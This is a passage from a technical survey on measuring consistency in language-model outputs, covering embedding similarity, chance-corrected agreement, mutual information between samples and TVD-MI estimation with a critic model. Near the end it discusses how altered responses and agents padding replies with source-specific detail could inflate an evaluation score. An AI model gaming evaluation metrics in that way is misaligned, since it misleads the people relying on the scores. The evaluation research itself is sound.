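c = (2 / (n(n − 1))) Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), over all pairs i < j

Some studies instead compare each reply with the average of all of them, which gives higher numbers. For n vectors of equal length, the second score is

s = √( (1 + (n − 1)c) / n )

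so ten replies with a mean pairwise similarity of 0.50 score 0.74. Results from the two methods are not comparable until one of them has been converted.

Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, used the second method. They gave 12 models eight decisions that a student might face, ten times each. Free-form replies scored 0.960. When the prompt required JSON, which puts a fixed label in front of each item, the score rose to 0.977. In pairwise terms, it rose from about 0.91 to 0.95. The gain disappeared when they removed the labels and punctuation and computed the embeddings again. JSON had raised the score because every reply contained the same labels, not because the models had become more consistent in what they wrote.

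Their method asks a model to separate facts, assumptions and emotional signals before deciding. One of them has patents pending on it. The gain persisted when they removed the labels, but in a further experiment they attributed about 45 per cent of it to the structure the method imposes and the rest to the three categories.

Anyone who measures similarity between texts can check how much of the agreement comes from a shared template by scoring the outputs again after removing headings, greetings, disclaimers, restatements of the question and anything else the prompt requires. A large drop in agreement means that the template produced much of it. Compression distance, which uses a file-compression program instead of embeddings, needs the same check.

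Scores also depend on the embedding program. Lee and Park scored replies written in Korean. When they used programs designed mainly for English, nearly all the replies scored close to the maximum and the effect of their method disappeared. Scoring the texts with a second program takes little work and would reveal such a problem.

Two replies can also have almost the same wording but recommend different actions. In an earlier experiment with 19 models, the method raised text similarity by 0.016, while agreement on the chosen action fell from 0.69 to 0.65. The researchers scored this agreement as 1 minus the ratio of the entropy to its maximum. If replies contain a decision, it is better to extract it and score it separately by exact match.

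### Repetition in open-ended replies

*Artificial Hivemind*, the best-known use of embedding similarity, measured how much models repeat themselves and how much they resemble one another. It used 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 replies to each from every model at a temperature of 1. The mean similarity between replies was above 0.8 for 79 per cent of model-request pairs, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for replies to unrelated requests. Mean similarities between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, a plot of the embeddings appeared to show two clusters, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

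*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that unrelated replies are too easy a comparison, because any two sensible replies to one request share a topic, a vocabulary and a rough length. It reanalyses replies from 43 of the original models, using pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 when Claude Fable 5 identified the ideas and 0.72 when a clustering program did. Between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs scored above 0.8, so a score that high doesn't show that two replies contain the same idea.

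The models do repeat themselves, though less than the comparison with unrelated replies suggests. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61.2 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

Counting ideas directly gives clearer evidence than the cosines. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label what each metaphor compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2 per cent of the original replies and weaving in 3.3 per cent, so one idea dominated, not two. In their own set of 750 replies from 15 models, 80.5 per cent used a river. This is strong repetition, but time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. People have also long compared time to a river, and neither paper has human replies to show whether people would vary more. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some but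 suspected that AI had written most of them.

Raising 2 to the power of the entropy in bits gives an effective number of answers, the number of equally common answers that would produce the same entropy. For the split of six, three and one, it is about 2.5. The result depends on what is counted. In the set of 750 replies, 132 offered several metaphors to choose from. Counting every metaphor gives an effective number of 6.23, while counting only the replies that gave just one gives 1.86.

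Embeddings can also become more varied without a matching increase in ideas. With a prompt to write as a poet who avoids clichés, one measure of embedding spread rose from 13.8 to 44.8, while the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a change that could be due to chance. The labelling was less reliable for these replies, because Claude Fable 5 could not assign a single idea to around four in ten of them, compared with two in ten for the plain prompt.

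### Comparing scores with human judgement

If two answers are the same when people consider them the same, automatic scores should be judged against human ratings. For *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected such ratings from 2,976 people. They used 100 prompts, half of them questions about a short story and half real requests to chatbots, and drew ten replies to each from one of three small open models. Each participant rated the similarity of five pairs of replies on a six-point scale. Each pair received at least five ratings, and its score is the average after dropping the highest and lowest. A prompt's consistency is the average score of all its pairs.

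They then tested four automatic scores. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases, while BERTScore and the Universal Sentence Encoder use embeddings. Over all pairs, the rank correlation with human ratings was between 0.71 and 0.75, with the sentence encoder highest. Counting shared words did almost as well as comparing embeddings. The results varied much more by model and type of prompt:

| Model | Story questions | Chatbot requests |
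|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.84–0.91 | 0.60–0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82–0.83 | 0.58–0.68 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53–0.66 | 0.51–0.57 |

(Each range covers the four scores.) Mistral wrote the longest replies by far, and all three models wrote longer replies to chatbot requests than to story questions. Length may therefore explain part of the pattern. If so, the scores would be least reliable on the long replies that current chatbots tend to write.

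Averaging over several pairs helps. When the task was to score one reply's consistency with the other nine, the sentence encoder's correlation rose to about 0.80, and semantic entropy did less well. A combination of 16 measures based on the model's token scores reached 0.82 without comparing texts, but it needs access to those scores and must be trained on human ratings.

Wu and colleagues conclude that automatic scores are not good enough to replace human raters. The raters did not fully agree with one another, which limits how high any correlation could go. A rank correlation can show that a score puts pairs in roughly the same order as people do, but not how high the score must be for two outputs to count as the same. A cut-off such as 0.8 therefore has to come from labelled pairs of the kind under study.

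### Correcting for chance

All the scores so far can be high because a model gives the same few answers to everything. Chance-corrected coefficients allow for this, and Krippendorff's alpha is among the most flexible:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between answers to the same prompt, and D_e is the average disagreement between answers drawn from the whole set regardless of prompt. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. When answers either match or don't, the formula becomes

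α = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e)

where A_o is the pairwise agreement averaged over prompts and A_e is the agreement expected by chance. In the earlier example of a model that mostly answers yes, with 82 per cent agreement by chance and 85 per cent observed, alpha is only 0.17. Fleiss's kappa has the same form and differs slightly in how it estimates chance. On a rating scale, alpha can also treat a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5.

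Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, used this version for ratings. They gave three models short profiles of 340 real participants in an American survey and asked how each person would have answered two questions about vaccines. The models predicted every answer ten times at a temperature of 0.2.

| Model | Are vaccines safe? (five options) | Confidence in federal oversight (three options) |
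|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.972 | 0.984 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.970 | 0.976 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.600 | 0.769 |

GPT-5.4-mini's alpha of 0.600 is lower than its raw agreement because the model used so little of the scale that many of its predictions could have matched by chance. Its most common prediction for each participant was "strongly agree" in 68 per cent of cases and "agree" in the rest. If its individual predictions split in the same way, two unrelated ones would match 56 per cent of the time, and an alpha of 0.600 would correspond to a raw agreement of about 83 per cent. A high alpha does not mean that the predictions are accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was almost perfectly consistent, but it predicted that 34 per cent of participants would disagree that vaccines are safe, when only 4 per cent did.

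In the extreme case, a model gives one fixed reply, such as a refusal, to every prompt. Its modal share, pairwise agreement and mean cosine are all 1, and its entropy is 0. Alpha is undefined because D_o and D_e are both zero. If the model instead answers "no" 999 times and "yes" once across 100 prompts with ten samples each, its pairwise agreement is 99.8 per cent, but its alpha is 0.

Neither number is enough alone, and a reader also needs to know how often the model gave each answer overall. It can also help to include similar yes-or-no questions with opposite correct answers, such as "Is 17 a prime number?" and "Is 18 a prime number?" A model that always answers yes will agree with itself perfectly on each, but its identical answers to the two questions will show that it isn't distinguishing between them.

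## What mutual information between samples measures

Like alpha, mutual information corrects for chance agreement, but it is above zero whenever one answer helps predict the other, even if the two don't match. Its value depends on what the experimenter allows to vary. If only the random draws vary, it is always zero.

### Zero bits from a fixed prompt

Take one model, one prompt x and two independent samples, Y₁ and Y₂. The program draws each sample without reference to the other, so the probability of any pair of answers is

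p(y₁,y₂|x) = p(y₁|x) p(y₂|x)

Mutual information is the average logarithm of the joint probability of a pair of samples divided by the product of their individual probabilities. Here the two quantities are equal for every pair, so the ratio is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and the mutual information is 0 bits.

Two independent samples from a model's answers to the same question have zero mutual information, however often they agree. If the model answers yes 99 per cent of the time, two samples match about 98 per cent of the time. But the second answer has a 99 per cent chance of being yes whether the first was yes or no, so the first doesn't help to predict it.

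This result assumes that the rate at which the model says yes is known. A person who had never used the model wouldn't know that rate and would learn something about it from the first answer. If the rate is unknown, it is a random quantity that both samples share, so the mutual information is no longer zero.

If many pairs of samples for a single prompt show more mutual information than estimation error can explain, the samples were not independent, perhaps because of a reused seed or a cache.

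### The prompt as a shared cause

Now suppose the experimenter picks a prompt X at random from a list and samples two answers to it. An observer who sees only the first answer can use it to guess the prompt, and then use that guess to predict the second answer.

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) use this effect to measure gaps in a model's knowledge. They train the model to predict pairs of answers to the same question, letting it see one answer while it predicts the other. The two answers are independent given the full question, but not always given only the information the model has picked up from it. For example, a model might give heads a 50 per cent chance because it has learned that the coin is fair, in which case seeing one toss won't change its prediction for the next. It might also do so because it can't distinguish between two coins with opposite biases,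 in which case one toss is useful evidence about which coin is being tossed.

The same reasoning sets an upper limit on what two samples can share. The information that Y₁ carries about the prompt and the other sample together can be split in two ways:

I(Y₁;X,Y₂) = I(X;Y₁) + I(Y₁;Y₂|X)

I(Y₁;X,Y₂) = I(Y₁;Y₂) + I(X;Y₁|Y₂)

The vertical bar means "given". The last term of the first line is 0, because the samples are independent once the prompt is fixed. Setting the two lines equal gives

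I(Y₁;Y₂) = I(X;Y₁) − I(X;Y₁|Y₂) ≤ I(X;Y₁)

By the data-processing inequality, processing a signal cannot add information about its source, so two samples can't share more information with each other than either shares with the prompt. The subtracted term is the information about the prompt that someone who had already seen the second answer would still gain from the first.

Two samples from one model have zero mutual information only if the prompt makes no difference to the model's answers. The chance that both samples give answer y is the average of p(y|x)² over the prompts. If the samples were independent, that chance would be the square of the average of p(y|x). The first value exceeds the second by the variance of p(y|x) across prompts, which is zero only when every prompt gives y the same probability.

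### Three models and two prompts

Suppose there are two equally likely prompts, "Is 17 a prime number?" and "Is 18 a prime number?" One model always says yes to both. A second always says yes for 17 and no for 18. A third answers like the second, but on each draw it has an independent 10 per cent chance of giving the opposite answer.

| Model | Agreement between samples | I(Y₁;Y₂) | I(X;Y₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
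| Always says yes | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Answer fixed by the prompt | 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Errs on 10 per cent of draws | 0.82 | 0.32 bits | 0.53 bits |

For the third model, both samples are right 81 per cent of the time and both are wrong 1 per cent of the time, so they agree on 82 per cent of pairs. Over the two prompts, yes-yes and no-no each have a probability of 0.41, and the two mixed pairs have 0.09 each. Each answer is equally common overall, so all four pairs would have a probability of 0.25 if the samples were unrelated. The mutual information is therefore

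0.82 log₂(0.41/0.25) + 0.18 log₂(0.09/0.25) = 0.32 bits

A shuffled-pair baseline estimates the 0.25. The mutual information between prompt and answer is 0.53 bits, higher than the 0.32 bits between two answers, because random error can affect both answers but not the prompt.

Mutual information is high when answers differ between prompts and recur within each prompt. It doesn't depend on accuracy, so if the second model swapped its answers and answered that 18 is prime and 17 is not, it would still score 1 bit. The answers of different models don't have to match either. If one model answers yes exactly when another answers no, their agreement is 0, but their mutual information is 1 bit over these two prompts.

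The score does depend on the choice of prompts. If 90 per cent of the questions had the answer yes, a model that always gave the right answer would score only 0.47 bits, because its answers would be easy to predict without seeing another sample. Dividing scores by the entropy of the answers makes them easier to compare across sets of prompts, and gives this model a 1 in both cases.

Long replies cause a different problem, because text other than the advice can raise the mutual information. With 15 equally likely questions, like those in the bird flu study, the mutual information can't exceed log₂ 15, or about 3.9 bits. A model could reach that limit by restating the question at the start of every reply, since each reply would then show which question it answered. If the model chose its advice by coin flip, two replies to the same question would give the same advice only half the time. This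 is another reason to extract the advice and score it separately.

The data-processing inequality also means that extracting or grouping answers cannot raise the true mutual information. It can raise pairwise agreement. In the earlier example of ten samples, agreement rose from 0.40 to 0.47 when a judge wrongly merged two groups. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) bases a method of scoring texts on the principle that removing relevant information should never raise the expected score, and notes that the inequality also holds for a wider family of measures called f-mutual information. The inequality applies only to the true values, so estimates from small samples can violate it.

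### What changes when something else is random

When the prompt is the random variable, mutual information measures responsiveness, or how much the output depends on the input. This use dates back to at least 2022. According to *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025), Sorensen and colleagues proposed choosing between prompt templates by the mutual information between inputs and the model's answers, and found that templates with higher values performed better.

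Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, used it to monitor training. They trained small open models on puzzles, mathematics and web shopping by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The total entropy of the model's reasoning, Z, has two parts:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

The second part is how much the reasoning varies for a given input. Developers often track it during training, but it doesn't show whether the reasoning depends on the input. For the model that errs on 10 per cent of draws, the 1 bit of entropy is made up of 0.53 bits that depend on the prompt and 0.47 bits of random variation. A model that ignored the question and flipped a coin would also have 1 bit of entropy, all of it random.

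Wang and colleagues found that training often produced reasoning that varied between samples but was much the same for every task, which they call template collapse. Their measure of mutual information fell before the success rate did, while variety between samples stayed high. Across training runs, mutual information had a modest rank correlation with success of 0.39. The correlations for measures of entropy were −0.11 to −0.14, so runs with higher entropy tended to have slightly lower success.

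The experimenter can instead fix the prompt and pick the model at random. Two samples from the same unknown model then share information only to the extent that models answer that prompt differently. If every model compares time to a river in nine replies out of ten, the samples agree often but share 0 bits, because every model is equally likely to make that comparison. This setup corresponds to the baseline that compares a model's agreement with itself to its agreement with other models.

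Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, measured how much a reply reveals about which model wrote it. They trained a classifier on replies from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek models released in 2024. It identified the right model for 97.1 per cent of new replies, while guessing would be right for 20 per cent. By Fano's inequality, this accuracy means that a reply carried at least 2.07 of the 2.32 bits needed to identify one of five models. For four sizes of one Qwen model, the accuracy was 59.8 per cent, which means only that a reply carried at least 0.39 of the 2 bits needed.

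Much of this information is about style, so a model can be easy to recognise even if it recommends something different each time. Shuffling the words of each reply hardly reduced the classifier's accuracy, and it could identify the chatbot from the first token alone about half the time. But it was still right over 90 per cent of the time after another model had rephrased or translated the replies, so the content differed between chatbots too.

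### A private coin flip

The random quantity can also be a choice that each instance makes for itself. Suppose an experimenter starts many conversations with the same prompt, which tells the model to flip an imaginary coin, remember the result without revealing it, and then answer two questions about it. The experimenter compares pairs of answers from the same conversation, then pairs from different conversations.

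| What the model does | Agreement within an instance | Information within | Agreement across instances | Information across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips once and keeps the result | 1 | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Flips again for every question | 0.5 | 0 bits | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Always says heads | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

Unlike agreement, mutual information within an instance can distinguish the model that keeps a result from the one that always says heads, because it is above zero only for the first. Mutual information across instances should be 0 bits for all three models, so measuring it also checks that the conversations were independent.

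A positive value within an instance still does not prove a hidden choice, because the model processes its first answer before it gives the second. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured this effect in 22 open models. He wrote six yes-or-no questions about each of 120 subjects, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. For each pair of questions, he filled in the model's first answer as yes in one conversation and no in another, and measured how the probability of yes changed for the second question. The two conversations differed by only one token, so any change had to come from that token. The first answer shifted the second, sometimes towards the same answer and sometimes away from it, and both kinds of shift count as mutual information. When Armstrong removed a single pattern from the hidden states, at most 17 per cent of the effect remained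 in any model.

The experimenter can rule out this route by copying the conversation before the first answer and asking each copy one question. But the copies contain the same text, so their answers are independent given that text. If the result of a coin flip differs between instances, something they have written must differ too. The difference could be in reasoning that the user doesn't see, or in a chance variation in wording. If every instance has written only "Ready", their hidden states are the same, apart from rounding, so they can't hold different results. Number-guessing experiments test whether a model can keep an unstated choice at all.

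### Using a third sample in place of the prompt

Conditional mutual information measures what two variables share beyond what a third already reveals:

I(Y₁;Y₂|Z) = Σ p(z) I(Y₁;Y₂|Z=z)

If Z is the prompt, the conditional mutual information between independent samples is 0. But a researcher with only three samples for each of several thousand questions can't measure the answer probabilities for each question. The researcher can instead use the third sample, Y₃, to sort the questions into a few large groups, such as those the model labelled yes and those it labelled no, and then measure how much the other two samples depend on each other within each group.

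One sample is an imperfect substitute for the prompt unless the model always gives the same answer to a given prompt. With the model that errs on 10 per cent of draws, if the third sample is yes, there is still a 10 per cent chance that the prompt was the one whose usual answer is no. The other two samples both contain evidence about which prompt it was, so they remain dependent. Conditioning on the third sample reduces their mutual information from 0.32 to 0.09 bits. Conditioning on two samples reduces it to 0.06 bits, and on three to about 0.025. It reaches 0 only when the samples conditioned on together identify the prompt.

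So a positive value doesn't show that the samples have anything in common apart from the prompt. A value of zero is ambiguous too. *A Conditional Mutual Information Analysis of Response Variety in Language Models* (Cukier, 2026) describes two ways to reach it, using the phrases on either side of a word. Given "looked", knowing whether "he" or "they" came before doesn't help to predict "up" or "down", because the two vary independently. Given "carpe", the next word is always "diem", so there is nothing to predict. Repeated samples likewise score 0 if the model picks each answer independently at random (the first case) or gives the same answer every time (the second).

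### Labels from models and from people

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, applied conditional mutual information to real labels. Their aim was to detect paid workers who let a language model do their labelling. Counting how often workers agree doesn't solve this problem, because two workers who use the same model will agree with each other. So Zhang and colleagues measured what two sets of labels share beyond a set that they generated with a model themselves:

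I(Y₁;Y₂|Z) = Σ p(z) Σ |p(y₁,y₂|z) − p(y₁|z) p(y₂|z)|

This is a form of TVD-MI, which replaces the logarithm with the absolute difference between the two probabilities. The result is not in bits, and for yes-or-no labels it can't exceed 1.

They used 3,459 social media comments that people had marked as hateful, offensive or toxic, and 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers that people had compared on a five-point scale. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, labelled every item three times at their default temperatures. In the comparisons between models, the third sample always came from the same model as the first. For the comparison with people, they took two human labels for each item and again conditioned on a label from one model.

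| Type of label | Same model twice | Two different models | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | 0.23–0.26 | 0.06–0.20 | 0.23–0.29 |
| Hateful | 0.03–0.08 | 0.004–0.06 | 0.16–0.19 |
| Offensive | 0.07–0.13 | 0.03–0.09 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Toxic | 0.07–0.16 | 0.04–0.14 | 0.17–0.24 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that two samples from models remain dependent after conditioning on a third, because every value is above the 0.05 they give for random labelling. Every value for the preference labels is above 0.05, but 20 of the 25 values for hateful comments are below it. The threshold is probably too high for yes-or-no labels. The measure uses absolute differences, which can't cancel out, so chance alone produces a positive value, and this value is larger with five labels than with two. For evenly split yes-or-no labels on 3,459 comments, it would be about 0.02. Every same-model value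 exceeds that, but several values for different models don't, so there is little sign of remaining dependence for those pairs.

An imperfect stand-in for the prompt is enough to explain the same-model values. With this formula, the model that errs on 10 per cent of draws in the two-prompt example scores 0.23, although its samples share nothing except the prompt. A higher score also does not mean that a model is more consistent. In that example, the score rises from 0 to a peak of 0.25 as the error rate goes from 0 to about 15 per cent, then falls back to 0 at 50 per cent. A score of 0.20 could therefore come from a model that agrees with itself on 86 per cent of pairs or one that agrees on 64 per cent.

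Comparing the first two columns is more informative. Across the five models and four types of label, a second sample from the same model had a higher value than samples from any of the other four models in 19 of 20 cases. The exception was GPT-3.5 on hateful comments. If all five models had the same probability of giving each label to each item, the values would be equal apart from sampling error. The models therefore seem to differ in which items they label inconsistently or in which label they favor for those items.

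Pairs of people scored higher than pairs of samples from one model in every case except GPT-4's preference labels, where people scored 0.225 and GPT-4 scored 0.256. This is the right comparison for detecting cheats because it shows that people's labels have something in common that a model's labels lack. On the preference data, GPT-4's labels shared more information with human labels than two experts' labels shared with each other, but after conditioning on another GPT-4 sample, the human pair shared more.

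For both pairs in the table, the third label came from the model. Conditioning on it removed much of what two samples from that model had in common but less of what two people had in common, so the table doesn't show that two people are more consistent with each other than a model is with itself. A fair test of consistency would condition the human pair on a third person's label, which was available because five people had labelled every comment.

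## Estimating shared information from a limited number of texts

Most of the worked examples above used known probabilities. In practice, an experimenter often has no more than a few hundred pairs of answers and has to estimate the mutual information from them. If the answers fall into categories, a small sample can make unrelated answers look related. If the answers are whole texts, hardly any two are identical, so counting matches doesn't work.

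Each pair below consists of two samples for one prompt, and each pair has a different prompt, because independent samples for a single fixed prompt share no information. Research on estimation mostly uses nats, which come from natural logarithms (ln) instead of log₂. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

### Counting discrete answers

The simplest method, the plug-in estimator, replaces the probabilities in the formula for mutual information with the observed shares. For the earlier model that errs on 10 per cent of draws, if 100 pairs split exactly as expected, the estimate is 0.22 nats (0.32 bits), the same as the value calculated from the true probabilities.

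In any small sample, some combinations of answers occur together more often than they would in the long run, which makes the estimate too high on average. With K_X possible answers on one side, K_Y on the other and N pairs, the upward bias for unrelated answers is approximately

(K_X − 1)(K_Y − 1) / 2N nats

For 100 pairs of yes-or-no answers, this bias is only 0.005 nats. With ten categories on each side, it is 81/200, so unrelated answers appear to share about 0.4 nats out of a possible 2.3.

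*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Bâ, 2026) derives the formula from the bias of entropy estimates. Mutual information equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. Small samples make each entropy estimate too low by about (number of categories − 1)/2N. The pair has K_X × K_Y categories, so its entropy is underestimated the most, and subtracting it makes the result too high. In Bâ's example, the true mutual information between drivers' ages and the severity of their insurance claims is 0.0097 nats, but the estimate from 100 drivers is about 0.03 nats too high.

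The obvious correction is to subtract the formula. This works fairly well for unrelated answers but not for a consistent model, because the formula assumes that every combination of answers can occur. If a model with ten possible answers always repeats its first one, only ten of the 100 combinations ever occur, and the plug-in estimate is slightly too low. Another correction uses the number of combinations that appear in the data, K_XY, and subtracts (K_XY − K_X − K_Y + 1)/2N. It suits the consistent model but removes only about half of the bias for unrelated answers. With 100 pairs and ten equally common answers, the average results in nats are:

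| | Unrelated answers | Second answer always repeats the first |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 2.30 |
| Plug-in estimate | 0.48 | 2.26 |
| After subtracting the formula | 0.07 | 1.85 |
| After correcting for observed combinations | 0.26 | 2.30 |
| After subtracting the average of shuffled pairs | 0 | 1.78 |

The last row comes from a permutation test, which doesn't need a formula for the bias. The experimenter shuffles the second answers among the prompts, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffled values reach the original estimate, that estimate is unlikely to be due to chance. But subtracting the average shuffled value from the estimate overcorrects for the bias when the answers are closely related. A permutation test is therefore better for deciding whether answers share any information than for measuring how much they share.

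A quicker test multiplies the plug-in estimate by 2N and compares the result with a standard chi-square table. Bâ's simulations support this test for yes-or-no answers with 50 or more pairs. With ten categories and 100 pairs, the threshold for significance would be 0.52 nats, barely above the 0.48 that unrelated answers produce on average, so the test would give far too many false positives. Bâ's correction doesn't help, because subtracting the same amount from both the estimate and the threshold doesn't change the decision.

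All of these methods fail as the number of categories approaches the number of samples. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) describes the same problem in measuring how much a network's internal on-off pattern reveals about the correct label for an input. When almost every input has its own pattern, the plug-in estimate approaches the full entropy of the labels, whether or not the network has learned anything about them. None of the four standard bias corrections tested in the paper made such estimates reliable. The paper recommends reporting the number of categories divided by the number of samples, and the share of categories with only one sample.

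Small samples inflate the plug-in estimate of shared information most when each distinct text is its own category. If 100 pairs contain 200 different texts, the estimate is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, even if the texts are unrelated. A permutation test can't show whether the paired texts are related, because every shuffle also gives 4.6 nats. Grouping texts by meaning reduces the number of categories but discards any information that the groups don't capture.

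### What a sample can certify

A more cautious aim is to certify that two texts share at least a certain amount of information. This means finding a lower bound that holds with, say, 95 per cent confidence whatever the distribution of texts. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no method can certify a large amount from a reasonable number of samples. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, extended the result to other measures of shared information. For ordinary mutual information, also called Shannon information, the ceiling is

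ln(2kN²)

where N is the number of pairs and k sets how often a method may exceed the ceiling. If a bound is valid 95 per cent of the time, it will stay at or below the ceiling with a probability of at least 0.95 − 1/k. For N = 100 and k = 20, the ceiling is ln 400,000, or about 12.9 nats, and the probability is 90 per cent.

The proof compares two distributions that can't be distinguished using a sample. The first covers an enormous number of possible texts. The second keeps the kN² most likely of these and replaces the rest with kN² equally likely texts. The second distribution has only 2kN² possible texts, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²), and mutual information can't exceed entropy. In N draws from either distribution, the rarer texts will almost certainly not appear more than once, so the pattern of repeats looks the same. A method that gives a valid lower bound for every distribution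 must give one no higher than ln(2kN²) for the second, so it will usually give one as low for the first.

The ceiling grows very slowly with the sample size, so certifying 50 nats with k = 20 would take at least 11 billion pairs. McAllester and Stratos note that the proof depends on requiring the bound to hold for every possible distribution, so a method that makes assumptions about the texts may exceed the ceiling.

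In many studies of self-consistency, the ceiling of 12.9 nats makes no difference because the true value is below it. With m equally likely prompts, two samples can share at most ln m nats of information, which is 2.7 nats for 15 questions and 4.6 for 100. The ceiling would matter only with more than 400,000 possible prompts and answers detailed enough to show which prompt produced them.

A value below the ceiling can't always be certified. If all 200 texts in a sample of 100 pairs are different, the pattern of repeats is the same whether or not the paired texts are related. Certifying any shared information from such a sample therefore requires a method that uses the content of the texts, not only the pattern of repeats.

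Robertson and Koyejo found that the logarithmic ceiling does not apply to bounded measures such as TVD-MI. This form of mutual information is

½ Σ |p(x,y) − p(x) p(y)|

and runs from 0 to just under 1. (The version that Zhang and colleagues used for labels has no ½, so its values are twice as large.) For N = 100 and k = 20, the ceiling on what can be certified is 1 − 1/400,000, so it is almost no restriction.

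Because TVD-MI is bounded, it distinguishes poorly between large amounts of information. If each of m equally likely prompts always produces its own distinct answer, TVD-MI is 1 − 1/m. Going from 10 prompts to 1,000 raises it only from 0.90 to 0.999, while Shannon information triples from 2.3 to 6.9 nats.

### Asking whether two texts have the same source

To estimate TVD-MI for whole texts, the experimenter makes a set of real pairs, each with two texts from separate instances given the same prompt, and a set of shuffled pairs, each with two texts from different prompts. The experimenter then gives the pairs, unlabelled, to a second language model, called the critic, which judges whether both texts in each pair have the same source. The estimate is the share of real pairs that the critic judges to have the same source (the true-positive rate) minus the share of shuffled pairs that it judges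 to have the same source (the false-positive rate). If these rates are 85 per cent and 30 per cent, the estimate is 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55.

Sampling error aside, the difference between a critic's acceptance rates for real and shuffled pairs is a lower bound on TVD-MI. TVD-MI is the largest difference between any event's probability among real pairs and its probability among shuffled pairs, and the critic accepting a pair is one such event. A better critic might achieve a larger difference. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (Robertson, 2025) shows that the best possible critic needs only to answer yes or no, not give a more detailed score. It accepts a pair whenever that pair is more probable among real pairs than among shuffled ones.

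With 200 real and 200 shuffled pairs, an estimate of 0.55 has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.08 if the pairs are independent. The bound also needs a small correction when there are few prompts. The definition allows the two unrelated texts to have the same prompt, which happens in 1/m of cases when there are m equally likely prompts. If the experimenter always uses different prompts for the shuffled pairs, they must multiply the difference by 1 − 1/m. For ten prompts, this reduces 0.55 to about 0.50.

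The experimenter should settle the critic's instructions before scoring the final pairs. Trying 20 versions and reporting the highest score would tend to select one that scored well by chance, and the result might no longer be a lower bound. In their published prompt, Robertson and Koyejo ask the critic to look for shared details that would be unlikely in texts from different sources, and to rate the gain as significant, little or none. The experimenter must therefore also decide in advance which ratings count as yes.

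Robertson and Koyejo tested the method on ten sets of source texts: two for translation, seven for summarisation and one for peer review of scientific papers. They gave GPT-4o-mini around 30 different instructions for each task. Some instructions were to do the task faithfully or in an unusual style. Others were to distort the content, for example by adding hints of a conspiracy to a news summary, or to make little effort. GPT-4o-mini also served as the critic and, in a separate comparison, as a judge of which of two responses was better. The experiment compared responses to the same source under different instructions, so it tests whether the critic detects lost or altered content, not whether the critic measures a model's consistency with itself.

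The main measure was the probability that a pair of faithful responses would score higher than a pair in which one response was distorted or low-effort. Guessing would give 0.5. TVD-MI achieved between 0.70 and 0.77 on translation and summarisation but only 0.54 on peer review. On nine of the ten sets, it did better than a judge with access to the source.

They then altered the responses to one set, summaries of Reddit posts, without changing their meaning. The table also includes an estimate of Shannon information based on another model's token probabilities.

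| Alteration | TVD-MI | Judge with source | Shannon estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.772 | 0.655 | 0.689 |
| Changing the case of letters at regular intervals | 0.707 | 0.598 | 0.618 |
| Adding coded tags | 0.745 | 0.667 | 0.582 |
| Adding a string of Xs | 0.759 | 0.649 | 0.614 |
| Inserting short markers throughout | 0.714 | 0.536 | 0.552 |

TVD-MI remained the most accurate, but the manipulation shrank the standardised gap between its average scores for good-faith and problematic responses by 1.5 on average, from about 7.2. The gap for another information-based method, which also uses token probabilities, shrank by only 0.2, although it started at 3.8. The test also used fixed alterations to one set of texts, rather than an opponent searching for the critic's weaknesses.

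Robertson and Koyejo caution that their theory covers only changes an agent makes to its own response using what is already in it. It does not cover an agent that adds source-specific detail simply to resemble other responses, and they didn't test this strategy. Such detail increases the shared information without making the response more useful. Restating the question in every reply would have the same effect.

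Their results show that shared information can be a poor measure of quality. For news articles, summaries written by people scored 0.636, only slightly higher than the 0.623 for summaries with invented conspiracies. In peer review, reviews written by people scored 0.818, lower than the 0.893 for reviews with altered experimental results.

The score also depends on the critic. Robertson compared GPT-4o-mini with Llama 3 70B as critics, and their rankings of the agents had a correlation of 0.872. That is close enough for broad comparisons, but absolute scores should not be compared between studies that use different critics.

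### Compressing two texts together

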